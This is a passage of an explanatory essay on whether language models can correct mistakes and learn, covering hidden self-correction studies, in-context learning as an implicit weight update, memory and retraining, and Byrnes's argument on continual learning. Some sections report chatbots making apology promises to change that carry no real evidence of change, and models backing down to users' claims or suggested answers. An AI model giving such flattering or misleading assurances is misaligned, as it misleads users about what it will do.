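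Some corrections may not appear in the text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of four open models. On school arithmetic, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error in their reasoning, and explicitly corrected it in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected 42.7% of the errors in school arithmetic and 81.9% of those in harder mathematics.

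The study calls the silent recoveries "hidden self-correction" and concludes that memorised answers do not explain them. But a model could reach the right answer by redoing part of the calculation without detecting that the earlier step was wrong, which would be a second solution rather than a correction under the strict definition.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of written text. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. In 72% of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model ended on the right answer in 52% of these cases. With four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer would reach the right one a third of the time.

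Answers that involved a switch were also more accurate than those that didn't, which the study attributes to the switching. This is weaker evidence than the pattern in the abandoned answers, because the two groups contained different questions. That pattern is harder to explain without some process that rejects superficially attractive options. The question also stayed the same, so the preferred answer changed without new input from outside.

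### Learning from the context

The remaining premise is that the weights do not change during a conversation. This is true of ordinary chats, but fixed weights limit a model less than they might seem to, because of in-context learning.

One theory treats in-context learning as inference about which task the text contains. Suppose a prompt gives the example "2 → 4" and asks for the number that goes with 5. The rule could be to double, to square or to add 2, so 10, 25 and 7 are all reasonable answers. If the prompt also includes "3 → 6", only doubling fits, and the answer should be 10. In terms of Bayes' rule,

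P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule).

The model can learn to make such inferences during training, so it doesn't need new weights to identify the rule. It can use a user's correction in the same way, as evidence about which answer is right.

Another theory is that reading a context has the same effect as changing the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this for a transformer block, the unit that most language models repeat many times. In each block, an attention layer combines information from the current token and the earlier ones into a list of numbers. A second network then processes that list, first multiplying it by a table of weights, W.

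Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and a_C its output with the context. The second network normally computes W × a_C. Dherin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to W that would produce the same result from a alone. It is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels. It follows that

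(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a) = Wa_C.

For example, suppose one row of W is (2, 1), the output without the context is (3, 4) and the output with it is (4, 4). The row gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 without the context and 2 × 4 + 1 × 4 = 12 with it. The formula adds 2 × (3, 4)/25, or (0.24, 0.32), to the row. The new row, (2.24, 1.32), gives 12 from (3, 4), the same result that the original row gives with the context.

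Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same list, a, so mathematicians call ΔW a rank-1 update. It is very limited because it changes the result only in the direction of a.

The formula covers a simplified block, and complete blocks need a further adjustment. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other current models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They asked Gemma 3 1B to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. With high-precision arithmetic, the altered model chose the same token at every step as the original had with the prompt. With lower precision, the two matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

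### What the equivalence does not show

Dherin and colleagues are clear that a chatbot does not retrain itself when someone talks to it. The computer never calculates ΔW or changes W. They call the update "implicit" because the ordinary calculation gives the same result as a different calculation that is never run.

The update is also specific to one token. In the example above, the change would contribute 0.24 × 4 − 0.32 × 3 = 0 for a token whose output without the context was (4, −3), even if the context should affect that token a lot. Goldwaser and colleagues had to calculate new weights for every token of the forecast. If the context is deleted, none of these updates is needed, and the original weights are still in place.

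The equivalence also does not show that anything useful has happened. It holds for any context, so a user's false claim corresponds to an update as exactly as a true claim does. It even holds for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues also write the updates as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, but they point out that any series of updates can be written this way.

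Their experiments are better evidence that the updates can resemble learning. They gave a small transformer examples of a linear relationship and compared the implicit updates with ordinary training on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions. The mathematical task was simple, though, and Goldwaser and colleagues warn that their own proofs do not show that a model runs such a learning algorithm when it reads a prompt.

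The result still weakens the argument from prediction. For the next token, adding context can have exactly the same effect as changing the weights. So anyone who accepts that changing the weights could correct an answer cannot dismiss a change of context just because the weights stayed fixed. The two kinds of change differ in how long their effects last.

### Conversations, notes and new weights

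A correction can survive in three places. Suppose the model now warns against mixing bleach and vinegar:

| What holds the correction | Later in the same chat | The same user's next chat | Other users' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Yes, while it remains in the context | No | No |
| A saved note | Yes, if the software inserts it | Yes, if the software inserts it | Usually no |
| Retrained weights | Only if the product switches to them | Yes, if the training worked | Yes, if the training worked |

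The conversation is the most fragile, because the software may drop or summarise earlier messages if a chat becomes too long, and the correction may be lost.

Memory features last longer, but they work only if the system saves an accurate note, finds it when it is relevant and puts it in the context, and the model then uses it. A note that mentions only vinegar may not help with an acidic toilet cleaner. A note can also preserve a bad lesson, as when models in Nakayashiki's experiment abandoned the better tool after one unlucky failure.

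Retraining can affect every user, but someone has to decide which conversations to use and what to reward. If a company trained on every exchange in which a user objected and the model backed down, it could teach the next version to back down more often. Developers can also use complaints to train a successor, so a product can improve without any one model learning from its own mistakes. An airline does something similar when it rewrites its procedures after an accident and trains new pilots to follow them.

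### "I will not do that again"

After a mistake, a chatbot may apologise and promise not to repeat it. The model generates this promise from the same weights and context as the rest of its reply. People often promise this when they apologise, and post-training may reward such promises because they sound considerate, so the model would be likely to make one even if its behaviour were not going to change.

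Bayes' rule makes the problem precise. A promise is evidence of a lasting change only to the extent that

P(promise | the change will last) / P(promise | the change will not last)

is greater than 1. Suppose the company may or may not train on the conversation next month. The weights and context at the time of the promise are the same either way, so its probability is the same and the ratio is exactly 1. The promise is no evidence at all about whether retraining will happen.

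Saved notes are slightly different, because the context may include instructions saying that the model has a memory tool. This could make the model more likely to promise to save something when it can do so. But a model can make the same promise when it has no such tool, or when it has one and doesn't use it. The evidence that it saved something is the saved note, which a user may be able to check.

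Within the conversation, the promise becomes part of the context, so it could make the mistake less likely, much as an instruction from the user might. A tester could measure this by deleting the promise from half of the copies of a transcript and comparing what happens next. Gumaan found that telling small models not to repeat a failed tool call had no detectable effect on the call's probability, so it would be unwise to assume that a promise works.

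A good explanation of the mistake doesn't make the promise much more reliable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an explanation could pass tests of the model's behaviour even if the calculation that produced it never used the real cause. Even a correct explanation won't be available in a later conversation unless the software has saved it.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

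The strongest argument about the limits of prediction comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model cannot acquire continual learning by imitating something that learns. His argument concerns lasting learning rather than the correction of a single answer.

Byrnes uses the term for more than remembering facts. The standard examples are AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years mastering a profession. Both form new concepts, use them to form others, and discover things nobody showed them.

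Suppose developers train a transformer on complete records of another program learning to play a video game, from its first random moves to expert play. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes accepts that the transformer could imitate the program at any stage in the records. But to keep improving as the program would, it must reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its context and temporary activity. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could find and run the other program's learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks a real transformer could imitate at most a few steps of learning.

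A limit on sequential calculation makes this more plausible. To produce one token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, 126 in the case of Llama 3.1 405B. Learning often takes many more steps, each depending on the one before.

Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment, which nobody has run. Developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't develop the subject further, because it would have to interpret the entire subject from scratch for every token. A student would gradually come to understand matrices and use that understanding to learn about eigenvectors.

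The most important reply is that a model can use what it writes in later calculations. Each token it generates goes back in at the first layer, so a 1,000-token explanation allows up to 126,000 layers of calculation in sequence. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation and build on it later. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing the explanations that help it most.

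Byrnes answers that these explanations only add more textbook material. The model still has to make sense of even good ones within the layers available for the next token, and some subjects may be too deep for that. Critics respond that the model also keeps and can reuse internal results from its earlier tokens, which work somewhat like updated weights. This is true, but each layer can use only results from the layers before it, so the most developed ideas are not available at the start of the next calculation. Only the chosen token passes directly from the last layer back to the first.

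Other critics think the limit Byrnes attributes to imitation comes from the transformer architecture. A network that carried a very large internal state from one step to the next could in principle store the changing weights of another learner. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that such a network could learn to do so in practice. Byrnes's argument also concerns models trained by imitation, whereas current models have had reinforcement learning too, which could reward learning during a long task.

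Some researchers report that transformers trained on the histories of other learners improve at new tasks without any change to their weights. Byrnes objects that a model can appear to be learning when it is only repeating strategies its teacher used. A suitable test would end the training histories well before the teacher reached its best performance, then check whether the transformer outperforms everything in them. If it kept improving as the teacher would have, Byrnes would probably be wrong about that kind of task.

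None of this supports the claim that a changed answer can never be a correction. Finding a false bracket or a wrong multiplication takes relatively few steps and uses concepts the model already has. A system could be very good at such corrections yet unable to build a new field of mathematics over many years. Byrnes also does not claim that the argument shows language models are unintelligent.

### Continual learning in 2026

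*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (an essay online by June 2026) defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which most AI systems still lack.

Researchers are trying to turn context into lasting changes to a model's weights. Dherin and colleagues combined the token-by-token updates for up to 100 inputs into one fixed change, called a "thought patch". In a one-layer model trained on a simple mathematical task, patches based on more inputs worked better on new inputs. The patch approximates the effect of the context, because the exact update depends on the token and no single change can generally replace the whole context.

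In February 2026, Sakana AI published a related method called Doc-to-LoRA. It trains a separate network to convert a document into a small set of added weights for a language model, without training the model on each document. A user's correction could presumably be converted the same way.

Byrnes would not count such methods as learning by imitation, because other software makes the lasting change. For users, it matters little which part of the system learns, as long as the result is reliable. But a system that updated itself after every conversation would have to decide which corrections were right and add them without making the model worse at what it could already do. If it accepted users' claims as readily as Claude Sonnet 5 accepted suggested answers in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, it would make many of the users' mistakes permanent.
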